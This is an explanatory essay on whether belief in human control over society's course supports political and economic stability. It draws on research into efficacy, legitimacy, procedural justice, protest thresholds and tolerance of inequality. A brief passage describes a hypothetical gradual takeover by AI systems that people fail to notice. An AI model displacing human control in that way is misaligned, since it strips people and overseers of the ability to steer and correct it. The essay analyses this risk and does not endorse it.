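# Does belief in human control hold societies together, and could advanced AI weaken it?

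## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Belief in human control is the belief that people, acting together, can steer what happens to their society. People who vote, join a union or write to a newspaper mostly assume that somebody could do something about their concerns. Psychologists study a related belief called collective efficacy, a group's confidence that it can solve its problems by joint effort. Political scientists have studied another, political efficacy, since the 1950s. More recently, researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether humans might lose control of their future to machines. Together, these areas of research suggest a worry that, if social order rests partly on people believing that humans are in charge, AI systems far more capable than people might damage that order by making the belief hard to hold, even if the systems did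 nothing hostile.

### Four beliefs that people run together

At least four beliefs have similar names. One of them, personal control, is a person's sense that their own actions determine what happens in their life. It is not a belief about politics.

In *Political Efficacy*, Arzheimer (2008) traces the term to the American researchers Campbell, Gurin and Miller, who in 1954 described it as the feeling that one person's political action can make a difference, so that doing one's civic duty is worth the trouble. Robert Lane noticed in 1959 that their survey questions mixed internal efficacy, the sense of being able to take part in politics, with external efficacy, the sense that government responds when one does. George Balch later confirmed this with data.

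Another belief is that some human authority is in charge, such as a president, a central bank, or an unspecified "they". Ordinary people can believe this without thinking they have any political influence themselves, as the subjects of an absolute monarch can.

The broadest belief is that humanity as a whole steers its future. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) says that human attempts to shape the world are currently the only goal-directed process influencing the future, and that more automated decision-making could change this. But the lack of any other such process does not show that humanity as a whole is steering, because people can pursue their own goals without having a shared one, as they do when a crowd leaves a football stadium.

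Belief in human control is the belief that people can control events by acting together, which differs from feeling in control of one's own life or having faith in a capable ruler. A surgeon can feel in command of her career and still think that politicians ignore her, and a committed voter can think that nobody steers the world economy. These beliefs partly depend on one another. Bandura (1982) argued in *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency* that collective efficacy is rooted in individual self-efficacy, because people who habitually doubt themselves do not easily form an effective group. Still, evidence about one of these beliefs is only indirect evidence about the others, and much of the evidence on this subject concerns personal control.

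### Having control and believing in it

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the loss of control to AI rarely explain what control is. They define being in control as being able to "set and get goals". The goals must be plausibly attainable and must not be things that would happen anyway, and whoever sets them must achieve them reliably rather than by luck. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise or the result of a fair lottery, even if they win it. A moon landing became a plausible goal only by the middle of the twentieth century.

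On one account, control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later. They must have a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. And the various parts of the system must work toward roughly the same goals. Control on this account comes in degrees, and one has to specify who has it and at what level. For example, a company can lose control of its customer service but keep control of its strategy.

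Humanity fits this scheme awkwardly. Chin and colleagues grant that it has no seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge as billions of people and countless institutions argue, trade and copy one another. They nonetheless think humanity can steer, citing the ozone layer as an example. Scientists detected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were thinning it, governments agreed to ban the chemicals, the bans took effect, and the layer has gradually begun to recover. They also count the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals as goal-setting on humanity's behalf. The ozone case was a favourable one, since it involved a single family of chemicals that fairly few firms made. It shows that humanity can sometimes steer, but how often it does so is much harder to establish.

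Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If litigants swamp the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, judges will get worse at finding the truth, even though no AI system runs the courts.

Having control differs from believing that one has it. The psychologist Ellen Skinner, whose 1996 framework Chin and colleagues cite, distinguished objective control, subjective control and the experience of exercising control. People can underestimate or overestimate how much control they have. Chin and colleagues interpret history as showing that humanity has largely set its own goals, even in the long periods when people believed those goals came from a divine order. Bandura remarked that many competent people suffer from a sense of inefficacy, while many less competent people do not.

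The belief also has effects of its own. In the laboratory studies that Bandura reviewed, people who thought they could influence an unpleasant event showed less bodily stress, and their performance suffered less, than people who thought they could not, even though both groups experienced the same event. In some experiments, having an opportunity for control lowered people's anxiety even though they never used it. Individuals in a laboratory differ greatly from whole countries, but the studies make it reasonable to treat the belief as a possible cause in its own right and not merely as a reflection of how much control people have.

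### Stability and legitimacy

Social stability means that institutions and rules, good or bad, persist without widespread violence, breakdown or mass refusal to comply.

A government is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. A society can be stable without normative legitimacy. Roman institutions upheld slavery for centuries and outlasted every slave revolt, though hardly anyone today would say that Rome's magistrates had the right to enforce it. Normative legitimacy doesn't guarantee stability either. The Weimar Republic had a democratic constitution but lasted only fourteen years. Stability doesn't strictly require descriptive legitimacy, because people also obey out of fear or habit, or because they see no alternative.

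Even if the argument about AI is right that belief in human control holds societies together, that belief might be preserving some societies that deserve to break up. And if a society stayed calm under the direction of machines, that would not prove that anyone, or anything, had the right to direct it.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about AI becomes easier to test once someone writes it out:

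1. Most people hold the belief in human control.
2. Social stability depends on their holding it.
3. AI systems far more capable than people would weaken it.
4. Nothing else would take its place.

If all four are true, such systems would make societies less stable by changing what people believe. If any is false, the conclusion does not follow, though it might still be true for another reason.

For the claim to hold, most people must believe that humans can shape what happens to their society. Surveys would count against this if majorities said that fate, God or impersonal forces settle what happens, whatever people do. If those surveys came from orderly countries, they would also show that a society can be stable without the belief.

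The claim requires that social stability depend on belief in human control. If that means no society can be stable without the belief, one long-lived society of convinced fatalists would refute it. If it means only that the belief helps, one such society would do little to undermine it, but the conclusion would be weaker, because a society can lose one of several supports and remain stable. Causation could also run the other way, with people believing in human control because they live somewhere orderly. Arzheimer describes a school of "elitist" democratic theory that denies that more efficacy is always better for order. On this view, high participation can overload a political system and destabilise it, so stability is greatest when citizens trust the government to respond (high external efficacy) but doubt their own ability to take part (low internal efficacy). Arzheimer also notes that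 efficacy in the United States fell sharply from the late 1960s. American institutions survived, which is some evidence against a strong version of the premise, although efficacy is not quite the same as belief in human control and did not fall to zero.

*Far more capable AI would weaken it.* People might instead go on believing in human control. They might regard even a very capable system as a tool and take the credit for what it does, or feel more in control because it gets them what they want. They might also keep believing, at least for a while, after they had lost control. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* includes a scenario in which AI systems take over gradually and people do not quite notice until society depends on them almost entirely. Later writers call a process of this kind gradual disempowerment. The premise would be false while the belief lasted, but this should not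 reassure anyone. Conversely, talk of superhuman machines could persuade people that they had lost control when they had not.

The claim holds only if nothing else would replace belief in human control. People who feel powerless may rely more on God or government, which psychologists call compensatory control, and some might come to rely on the AI systems themselves. Evidence that such substitutes kept people cooperating would count against this premise. A faith that consoles people without getting them to pay their taxes or accept a court's ruling would not be an adequate substitute.

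Nobody appears to have argued this whole chain in print, though the relevant writing spans so many disciplines that someone may well have done so unnoticed. The closest precedent is a 1982 article by Bandura, which doesn't discuss AI. He argued that the strength of groups, and even of nations, lies partly in people's sense that they can solve their problems together, and that modern conditions were eroding this sense. Complex technologies regulate daily life, but most people neither understand them nor expect to influence them, so they "grudgingly relinquish control to technical specialists and to public officials". He thought layers of bureaucracy and dependence on events abroad made this worse. His argument is a version of the second and third premises, applied to older technologies. But Bandura feared that societies would fail to fix their problems, not that they would fall apart, and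 he did not ask what might replace the lost confidence. He also observed that narrow interest groups were becoming more effective just as the public felt more helpless, and he suspected that these groups were blocking one another. People's sense of collective power can therefore decline for reasons unrelated to how powerful machines are.

Writers on AI have mostly asked whether humans will keep control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* is about whether humans have control, and leaves open what happens to a society that stops believing they do.

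### How researchers measure these beliefs

The best-known question on personal control comes from the World Values Survey (2021), a long-running programme of national surveys. In the 2010–2014 wave, interviewers in about 59 countries and territories told respondents that "some people feel they have completely free choice and control over their lives", while others feel that "what they do has no real effect on what happens to them". Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1, "no choice at all", to 10, "a great deal of choice". Of the roughly 88,000 who answered, about 76% chose 6 or higher and under 3% chose 1.

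The 2005–2009 wave of the World Values Survey (2021) included a question on fate. It contrasted the view that "individuals can decide their own destiny" with the view that it is "impossible to escape a predetermined fate". The scale ran from 1, "everything in life is determined by fate", to 10, "people shape their fate themselves". About 62% of those who answered chose 6 or higher, and about 12% chose 1. These percentages come from raw counts of the people in the data files, and the catalogue that publishes them carries a warning against reading them as figures for whole populations. The two waves also cover different sets of countries. Given these limits, the comparison is only rough, but outright fatalism looks much more common than an outright sense of having no choice.

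The standard survey items for external efficacy date from the 1952 American election study. According to Arzheimer, the University of Michigan researchers chose them because they found them interesting and relevant at the time, and did not derive them from any theory. The British household survey Understanding Society still uses two of them in its *Questionnaire Module Main Survey*. Respondents rate "People like me don't have any say in what the government does" and "Public officials don't care much about what people like me think" on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", where agreement means low efficacy.

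None of these questions directly measures belief in humanity's control. The free choice question is about the respondent's own life, and it doesn't separate having options from having an effect. The fate question uses the word "people" at one end of the scale, but its introduction is about individuals. The efficacy items are about people like the respondent, who may think that other kinds of people have plenty of say.

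Two older instruments come closer to measuring this belief. The psychologist Julian Rotter's 1966 scale, which UC San Diego reproduces in full, has 29 pairs of statements, and respondents choose the statement in each pair that they believe more. One pair contrasts the view that in world affairs "most of us are the victims of forces we can neither understand, nor control" with the view that through political and social activity "the people can control world events". That is very nearly the belief in question. But the scoring combines this answer with others about exam grades, friendship and luck, so the total alone doesn't show whether a respondent is pessimistic about world events or about exam grades.

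The other instrument is in the World Database of Happiness' *Study Renshon (1974)*. In 1970, Renshon asked 423 Pennsylvania undergraduates whether world affairs had grown so complex that "even our elected officials have difficulty keeping control of events". This is a fair test of the belief that some human authority is in charge, but Renshon combined it with nine other questions under the label "personal control", which suggests that researchers readily conflate these beliefs.

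A survey question that measured belief in human control directly would have to ask about people acting together as a society or as humanity, and separate whether they *could* change their shared course from whether they are directing it now. Until pollsters regularly ask such a question, the premise that most people hold this belief is a plausible guess based on related beliefs.

### Revolt and withdrawal

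"Less stable" covers two different kinds of failure. In revolt, people refuse to obey and try to overturn the rules or the rulers. In withdrawal, they no longer bother to vote, volunteer or take disputes to court, and they comply only when someone is watching.

Protest and apathy may have nearly opposite causes. Bandura predicted protest from people who are confident of their own abilities but face an unresponsive system, and apathy from people who doubt their abilities and see that nobody else's efforts work either. He cited studies in which protesters believed more strongly than non-participants that they could influence events, which contradicts the common saying that hopelessness breeds militancy. If he was right, an AI system that convinced people they were powerless would be more likely to stop them voting than to make them protest. Withdrawal is also much harder to see than protest.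 By the definition of stability above, a country where most people had quietly given up would still count as stable until too few of them were willing to serve on juries, pay taxes or defend it.

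## Why might political order depend on people believing they have a say?

Governments rely on far more obedience than they could enforce. A tax office audits only a small share of returns, and a court that orders a father to pay child support mostly expects him to pay without being forced. In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) argue that legitimacy in the descriptive sense makes this kind of obedience more likely. On their account, people who accept their government's right to rule are more willing to vote, volunteer for military service and help with local problems. They are also more willing to do what the state could in principle force them to do, such as pay taxes. One possible reason people accept their government's right to rule is that they believe they have a say.

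### What people think gives rulers the right to rule

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic list of three grounds on which people think it right to obey authority. Traditional authority, such as that of a patriarch or hereditary prince, rests on very old custom. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to an exceptional person, such as a prophet or a great demagogue. Legal authority rests on the belief that rulers hold office under valid rules and act within them.

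Weber's three grounds for legitimate authority, which are tradition, legality and charisma, don't include a belief that ordinary people influence the government. A peasant could obey his lord because his grandfather had, and a motorist can pay a fine because an authorised official issued it, without holding that belief. Weber even counted some elected rulers as charismatic, since voters can choose a leader out of personal devotion. His account therefore supports the weaker claim that stable rule needs some belief in its rightness. People might believe that they have a say, or that their ruler holds the Mandate of Heaven, as Chinese emperors claimed. Weber also thought that, in practice, much obedience came from fear and the hope of reward.

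In 1965 the political scientist David Easton distinguished between specific support, which is satisfaction with what a government delivers, and diffuse support, which is goodwill towards the regime itself and can survive unpopular decisions. A farmer may hate this year's cut in subsidies and still think that parliament had every right to make it. Easton compared diffuse support to a reservoir that a regime can draw on in bad years. A regime with only specific support would be in danger in every recession. People who think they can vote a government out have a reason to blame its ministers rather than the constitution for their troubles, so this belief could help to maintain diffuse support.

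For *The Civic Culture* (1963), Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba surveyed about 5,000 people in the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Mexico on whether they believed they had a say in government. About three-quarters of Americans and six in ten Britons said they could do something about a national law they considered unjust. The figure was under four in ten in West Germany and Mexico, and under three in ten in Italy. At least half the respondents in every country thought they could do something about an unjust local regulation.

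Most of these confident citizens had never tried to influence anything. Almond and Verba argued that the belief works partly as a myth. They thought that citizens who believe they could act if necessary feel loyal to the system and mostly leave politicians alone, while politicians who share the belief take care not to provoke them. On this view, a democracy can function for a long time even if citizens hardly ever use the influence they believe they have.

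The two countries with the longest record of stable democracy had the most confident citizens, but five countries is a very small sample, and the causation could run the other way. Americans and Britons may have felt competent because their institutions had responded to them for generations. West Germans became considerably more confident in the years after the survey, when their new democracy was already working, which suggests that institutions create the belief at least as much as they depend on it. Italy's democracy also survived, even though Italians had a low opinion of their own influence.

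### Why losers accept decisions

An election or a court case produces losers, and political order depends heavily on whether they accept the result. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1991 that losing parties comply when they expect a fair chance of winning later under the same rules.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a term in office is worth 10 to a party that has just lost an election. If it accepts the result, it gets nothing now but has a 40% chance of winning next time, so accepting is worth 4. If it tries to seize power, it has a 20% chance of holding office for both terms, worth 20, but it loses 3 in the fight whether or not it succeeds. Fighting is then worth 0.2 × 20 − 3, or 1, so the party accepts defeat. Now suppose its members come to believe that the winners will rig the next election, leaving them only a 5% chance of winning. Accepting is now worth only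 0.5, so they fight, and the only thing that has changed is their belief about their future influence.

This explanation has limits. A permanent minority, such as a small ethnic group whose party never wins, has little reason to accept a loss in the hope of winning next time. Przeworski also pointed out that an election shows the losers roughly how many people would be against them in a fight. They may accept the result because they can see they are outnumbered, whatever they think of the procedure.

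Another reason, according to psychologists, is that people care about being heard even when it gets them nothing. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this by giving about 180 undergraduates a scheduling task with a goal that the experimenter set. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal. Others gave it after hearing the goal and learning that it was final. A third group had no chance to comment.

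Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke when it was too late still rated it fairer than did those who never spoke. Both kinds of voice also made students feel more in control, which explained some but not all of the gain in perceived fairness. Lind and his colleagues concluded that people value voice partly for the influence it might bring and partly for its own sake, perhaps because being listened to shows them that they count as members of the group.

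If so, a sense of fairness can survive the loss of real influence, at least for a while. But the stakes in the experiment were tiny, and rating a procedure as fair is very different from obeying a law one hates. The students also spoke only once. In experiments from the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger found that having a say could make people more resentful when decisions kept going against them and they learned that others also thought the results unfair. So a town that consults the public every year and ignores every answer may be worse off than one that never asks.

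### Do fair procedures make people obey?

Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, studied these ideas outside the laboratory. His 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law* is based on a survey of Chicago residents. *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review by Hamilton (1991), describes the survey's design. In the spring of 1984, interviewers questioned a random sample of 1,575 people by telephone for about 25 minutes each. A year later they questioned 804 of them again. In the first round, 652 people had recently dealt with the police or courts in a matter where they had something at stake, as had 291 in the second.

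Tyler argues that people obey the law largely because they think it right to do so, and that they think this partly because they regard the authorities as legitimate. That legitimacy depends a great deal on whether the authorities follow fair procedures, and people judge procedures fair partly because they get to put their case, even if they lose. Each of these claims conflicts with the view that people obey only when it benefits them.

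Tyler's own summary, *Obeying the Law in America*, ranks personal morality above legitimacy as an influence on compliance, though both mattered independently of how likely people thought they were to be caught. This ranking weakens the case that social order depends on people having a say. People who don't shoplift because they think theft is wrong will presumably still not shoplift if they lose faith in their government. Morality of this kind doesn't require elections. *Legitimacy versus morality* applied Tyler's model to 1,000 drivers in Shanghai and also found that moral views consistently influenced compliance, across laws on public disturbance, traffic, illegal downloading and distracted driving.

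Hamilton admired the Chicago study but thought its most impressive part, the analysis of how people changed between two interviews, needed the most careful replication. Interviewing the same people twice helps to establish what causes what, but these analyses used the smallest samples and the most complicated statistical models, and other models might have fitted the same data. Research of this kind had also mostly asked the general public about offences like unpaid parking tickets and excessive noise, as Papachristos, Meares and Fagan remark in *Why Do Criminals Obey the Law?* Such surveys reveal little about people who carry illegal guns, and less about people who might join an insurrection.

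The sharpest criticism came in 2017 from the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep, who challenged the common view that research had plausibly shown that fair treatment by police makes citizens more law-abiding. They accept that people who think the police are fair also tend to think them legitimate and report obeying the law more. But they dispute that this shows a police force could increase obedience by treating people better. Someone brought up to respect authority may describe the police as fair, call them legitimate and keep to the speed limit, without any of these causing the others. Officers may also be more polite to drivers who are polite to them.

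Political scientists had the same argument about the United States Supreme Court. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski thought fair procedure made the Court legitimate and so helped people accept unpopular rulings, while James Gibson questioned the direction of causation. People who already revere the Court may simply assume its procedures are fair. Mondak (1999), in *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice*, observed that neither side had conclusive evidence.

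Nagin and Telep (2020) reviewed the newer research in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* and reached much the same conclusion about crime. However, they found encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes and that some kinds of community policing improve citizens' opinions of the police. Thacher, in *The limits of procedural justice*, likewise finds convincing evidence that perceived fairness and legitimacy are correlated, but little evidence that efforts to make policing fairer substantially increase public cooperation.

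*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) describes a field trial in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. The researchers picked 40 high-crime street segments in each city and randomly assigned half to officers who received 40 hours of training in letting people speak, staying neutral, showing respect and conveying trustworthy motives. The comparison officers got half a day on patrol tactics and data collection. The trial lasted nine months in each city, and observers who didn't know which officers had the training rode along on 129 shifts.

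The trained officers behaved more fairly and made many fewer arrests. Recorded crime fell by 14% on their streets relative to the others, and residents there were less likely to think that police harassed people or used unnecessary force. But residents' views of police legitimacy, which were supposed to explain the drop in crime, did not differ significantly between the two groups of streets. The study could have missed a difference, because its officers accounted for only about half to three-fifths of police time on the streets they patrolled, so residents also met many untrained officers, and the pandemic cut the follow-up survey in Houston to 109 people.

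The pattern has appeared elsewhere. Mazerolle, Bennett, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, pooled earlier evaluations and found statistically significant gains in compliance, cooperation and every other outcome they examined except legitimacy. By contrast, Posch defends a causal role for fair treatment in *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, a doctoral thesis based on a Scottish police trial and five online experiments. However, volunteers answering questions online are in a quite different situation from drivers deciding whether to speed.

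Fair treatment probably does some good. It is plausible but unproven that having a say leads people to see authority as legitimate, and that this leads them to obey it. Even if this were proven, it would be a finding about how officials treat individuals, and a person can find a traffic officer courteous while believing that nobody is in control of the country.

### Results, force and expectations

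Other accounts of political order give much less weight to having a say. One is that people tolerate governments that provide for them. Hamilton noted that Tyler himself cites research in which revolutionary leaders complain mostly about who gets what, and much less about procedures. She suspected that his findings might hold only in stable, prosperous democracies, because people who are short of food may take little comfort from being free to complain about it. Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy had collapsed in a country with an income per head above about $6,000, in 1985 dollars. This is consistent with the idea that prosperity keeps democracies alive, but it doesn't show that citizens' beliefs are irrelevant, since people in rich democracies may also feel they have more say.

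Another account is that order rests on force. Most people in a police state obey because disobedience is dangerous, and dictators have usually had to worry more about the opinions of a few generals than about those of the public. Milan Svolik, a political scientist who studies dictatorships, counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed only 32.

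But force needs people to apply it. David Hume argued in 1741 that a tyrant might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards by their opinions. A soldier has good reason to fire on a crowd if he expects his comrades to fire too, and good reason not to if he expects them to put down their rifles. A protester's choice also depends on what others will do, since protesting among half a million people is much safer than protesting alone. On this third account, order depends on what each person expects everyone else to do, so people may obey a government that nearly all of them privately despise.

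### How one person can turn quiet into revolt

In 1978 the American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how such expectations can produce a riot. His model gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. Somebody with a threshold of 0 will protest alone, and somebody with a threshold of 5 waits until five people are on the street. The economist Timur Kuran later used the idea to explain revolutions, with ten-person examples much like this one:

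| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the first society | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold in the second society | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In the first society, A protests alone. Everyone else will join only if at least two people are already protesting, so they all stay home. A visitor would think that the country was calm and that A was unusual.

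The second society is the same except that B will join after one other person protests, instead of two. A goes out, so B joins. Two protesters are enough for C, and three are enough for D. The rest follow in turn up to J, who needs nine others, so all ten people end up protesting.

The average threshold is 4.6 in the first society and 4.5 in the second, so the two would look almost the same in an opinion poll. Changing one person's threshold can also stop a revolt. If E in the second society would join only once five others were protesting, the protest would end with A, B, C and D. Kuran added that people living under repression hide their real views, so neither the rulers nor the opposition know the thresholds. In a survey taken after the East German regime fell in 1989, about three-quarters of respondents said the revolution had completely surprised them.

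Thresholds depend partly on beliefs about collective power, since people who think protest can succeed will join a smaller crowd. If this belief grew a little in the first society, everybody's threshold might fall by one, except A's, which is already 0. B and C would then need only one companion each, and the whole town would end up protesting. If everyone in the second society instead lost a little faith in protest and each threshold rose by one, even A would need a companion, so nobody would protest.

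The belief that people can change things by acting together may support a regime or bring it down. It gives losers a reason to wait for the next election if the opposition can win, but leads them to protest if there are no such elections. This complicates the premise that stability depends on belief in human control, because a dictator may be safer if the public gives up hope of change. People would still work grudgingly and leave taxes unpaid under such a regime.

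China's censors seem to act on this reasoning. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts compared social media posts that censors had removed with those they had left up. The censors allowed many fierce criticisms of the government but tended to remove posts about events that might bring people together on the street, even when the writers supported the government.

The model can mislead, though, because a bigger crowd doesn't always attract more people. In an experiment before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told randomly selected students how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had expected became less likely to go, apparently because they felt less needed. But this annual march was legal and fairly safe at the time, and safety in numbers probably matters more where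 the police may shoot.

### Autocracies whose citizens report little influence

If order required people to believe they have a say, long-lived autocracies should be rare, or their citizens should feel influential. One party has ruled China since 1949. A team led by Gary King asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Taken at face value, the answers show that people in China felt they had more say than people in Mexico did, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had governed for seven decades.

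The researchers suspected that the two populations were using the words differently, so they asked respondents to rate imaginary people on the same scale, including one who suffers in silence because nothing can be done. Roughly 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below that person. This result is the best reason to be careful with international rankings of efficacy, including those based on the survey questions that Arzheimer describes. It also suggests that a large state can be orderly even when many of its citizens think they have almost no influence.

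The government's results may better explain China's stability. In 2016, 93% of Chinese respondents said they were satisfied with the central government, according to surveys that Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jesse Turiel published in 2020. They were less satisfied with township officials, the ones they actually meet. Fear inflates such figures to some extent. When Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick later used a method that let respondents express opinions without revealing them individually, support for the party dropped from above 90% to between 50% and 70%. Even the lower figure implies that many people accept a party they cannot vote out.

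These cases count heavily against the claim that a society can be stable only if its citizens feel influential. They are weaker evidence against the broader claim that stability depends on believing humans are in control, because a Chinese citizen who has no say may still be sure that the party controls the country's direction, and may be proud of that direction. Calm is also a poor guide to how secure a regime is. The Soviet Union looked solid to most observers in 1985, but it had collapsed by the end of 1991.

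### Democracies that are losing trust

In many democracies, belief in having a say is weak and trust is falling, which allows a test of what happens when people lack that belief. In late 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed about 60,000 people in 30 countries. Only about 30% thought their political system let people like them have a say. Among those who felt they had a say, 69% trusted their national government, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none.

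The gap is large, but it doesn't show that having a say produces trust. People tend to feel both influential and trusting when their party is in power, and both feelings may fade when it loses.

Trends over time are more informative. In 2025, Viktor Valgarðsson, Will Jennings and colleagues published the most thorough study of them, using more than 3,000 surveys from 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. Across democracies, trust in parliaments, which are supposed to represent citizens, fell by about nine percentage points between 1990 and 2019, while trust in the police, who enforce the rules, rose by about 13 points.

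More recent figures are mostly worse. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported in 2025 that a median of 64% of adults across 12 high-income democracies were dissatisfied with how their democracy was working, up from 49% in 2017. Later that year it found that 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, down from 73% in 1958.

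None of those 12 democracies has collapsed, and their citizens still pay most of their taxes. Distrust has not led to a general retreat from politics either. American turnout in the 2020 presidential election was the highest since 1900, although trust in the government was close to its lowest recorded level. A democracy can evidently last for decades while most of its citizens doubt that their government listens to them. Easton's reservoir may be deeper than the polls suggest, or prosperity, habit and policing may account for more of the stability. The damage may also be slow, and the surveys may have recorded only its start.

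The attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021 shows why it is risky to look only at national averages. Many of the rioters believed that their opponents had stolen the election, so they no longer trusted the promise of a fair chance next time. They also believed that they could still reverse the result by acting together.

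## Why might economic peace depend on people believing they can shape their prospects?

Some economists argue that people who do badly in the economy may accept it peacefully if they expect a fair chance later, much like a party that loses an election. Most people earn less than their country's average income, because a few very large incomes pull the average up. In a democracy this majority could vote to take far more from the rich than it usually does, and elsewhere it could revolt. One possible reason it does neither is that people expect to become better off themselves.

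### The tunnel effect

In *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, the economists Hirschman and Rothschild (1973) compared a growing economy to a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the right lane starts to move, a driver stuck in the left lane cheers up because he assumes the jam has cleared and his lane will move next. If only the right lane keeps moving, he begins to suspect foul play, and eventually he and the drivers around him may force their way across the line. Hirschman called the early good mood the tunnel effect. A labourer whose cousin finds a factory job may also feel more hope than envy for a while, since he now knows such jobs exist for people like him.

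Hirschman's evidence came mostly from Latin America. In a 1961 survey of Rio de Janeiro's favelas, nearly half the respondents said their situation had worsened over the previous five years, and another three in ten said it was much the same. Yet most thought industrial growth had benefited people like them, and they explained this almost entirely by the jobs that friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found.

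Rothschild's mathematical appendix shows how hope can turn to anger without any new event. Suppose that B's income grows at a steady rate g while A's stands still. After t years, A's satisfaction has changed by

(β + γe^(−ht)) × g × t

Here γ is the weight A gives to his expected future income, β is the weight he gives to B's income (negative if he is envious), and h is how fast he stops believing that B's gains will reach him. With the invented values γ = 1, β = −0.2 and h = 0.2, A grows more satisfied for about three years, is back where he started after eight, and then gets steadily unhappier. No particular event causes the turn in the third year, which is why Hirschman thought the effect treacherous for rulers, who may mistake the early calm for lasting support. In the "J-curve" theory of revolution, by contrast, a sudden downturn after a long boom sets off the revolt.

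The effect also requires people to identify with those who are getting ahead. If one ethnic or religious group makes most of the gains, the others may feel cheated from the start. Hirschman thought this had probably happened in Nigeria and Pakistan, which had both recently suffered civil wars. More homogeneous countries can tolerate inequality for longer, but he reasoned that they might then face a worse reversal.

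Hirschman's argument is about hope, which doesn't require a sense of control. He pointed out that the tunnel effect works well where people put success down to chance, because anyone may be lucky next time. Where they put it down to hard work, he thought the outcome was uncertain, since those left behind might blame themselves, envy the winners or try harder. So people who think life is a lottery could be quite tolerant of inequality.

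He also thought that people tolerate inequality less when they believe someone decides who gets ahead. If a ministry hands out the good jobs, those who miss out will suspect favouritism, whereas in a decentralized market they may just think they were unlucky. He concluded that centrally planned economies had to be more equal, whether or not their rulers wanted equality. This counts against a simple version of the claim that belief in human control keeps the peace, because people who think humans steer the economy also have someone to blame for it.

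Later evidence supports the theory's claim about hope better than its claim about anger. Claudia Senik, a French economist, reported in 2004 that Russians in the turbulent 1990s were more satisfied with their lives when people with similar characteristics earned more, as Hirschman would have expected. She later found the opposite in Western Europe, where incomes were more predictable and people could presumably learn less about their own prospects from a neighbour's pay rise.

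China may be a test of the prediction that people grow angry and revolt when they stop believing effort pays off. Michael Alisky, Scott Rozelle and Martin Whyte compared surveys in which more than six in ten Chinese respondents agreed in 2014 that effort is always rewarded in their country, but fewer than three in ten agreed in 2023. No revolt has followed so far. One could still come, since the theory has no time limit, but that also makes the theory hard to refute. Some people may also be angry but afraid to show it.

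### When poorer people vote against redistribution

Hirschman's driver has to guess his prospects from what happens to other people. In *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution* (2001), Bénabou and Ok asked whether people who know their true odds could still be hopeful enough to vote against taxing the rich. Many economists had thought they could not, because most people cannot end up above the average income if most people are always below it. Poor people who opposed high taxes therefore seemed to be fooling themselves.

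Bénabou and Ok showed that people with below-average incomes can rationally oppose redistribution because they expect to move up, if three conditions hold. The tax policy must last long enough to affect future incomes. Voters must not be too averse to risk, because redistribution also insures them against becoming poorer. And expected future income must be a concave function of present income, meaning that an extra dollar today raises a poor family's expected future income more than a rich family's.

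One of their examples, chosen to resemble the United States in 1990, has three income groups. The last column comes from simple arithmetic on the other figures.

| Group | Share of people | Income now | Child's chance of being poor, middle or rich | Child's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 33% | $16,000 | 50%, 50%, 0% | $26,000 |
| Middle | 44% | $36,000 | 38.5%, 30%, 31.5% | $45,625 |
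| Rich | 23% | $91,000 | 0%, 60%, 40% | $58,000 |

The average income is $41,872 in every generation, and 77% of people earn less than that. Suppose everyone votes on whether to share all income equally, starting with their children's generation. A middle-group parent expects her child to earn $45,625 without the plan and $41,872 with it, so she votes against it, as do the rich. The plan gets 33% of the vote and loses, even though everyone has judged their children's odds correctly.

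The table also shows the concavity. People in the middle group earn $20,000 more than people in the poor group, and their children can expect to earn $19,625 more, or about 98 cents for each extra dollar the parent earns. People in the top group earn $55,000 more than people in the middle group, but their children can expect to earn only $12,375 more, or about 22 cents for each extra dollar. The middle group's expectations are high because nearly a third of its children will become rich. Most of its children will still earn less than average, so the number of people above the average never grows.

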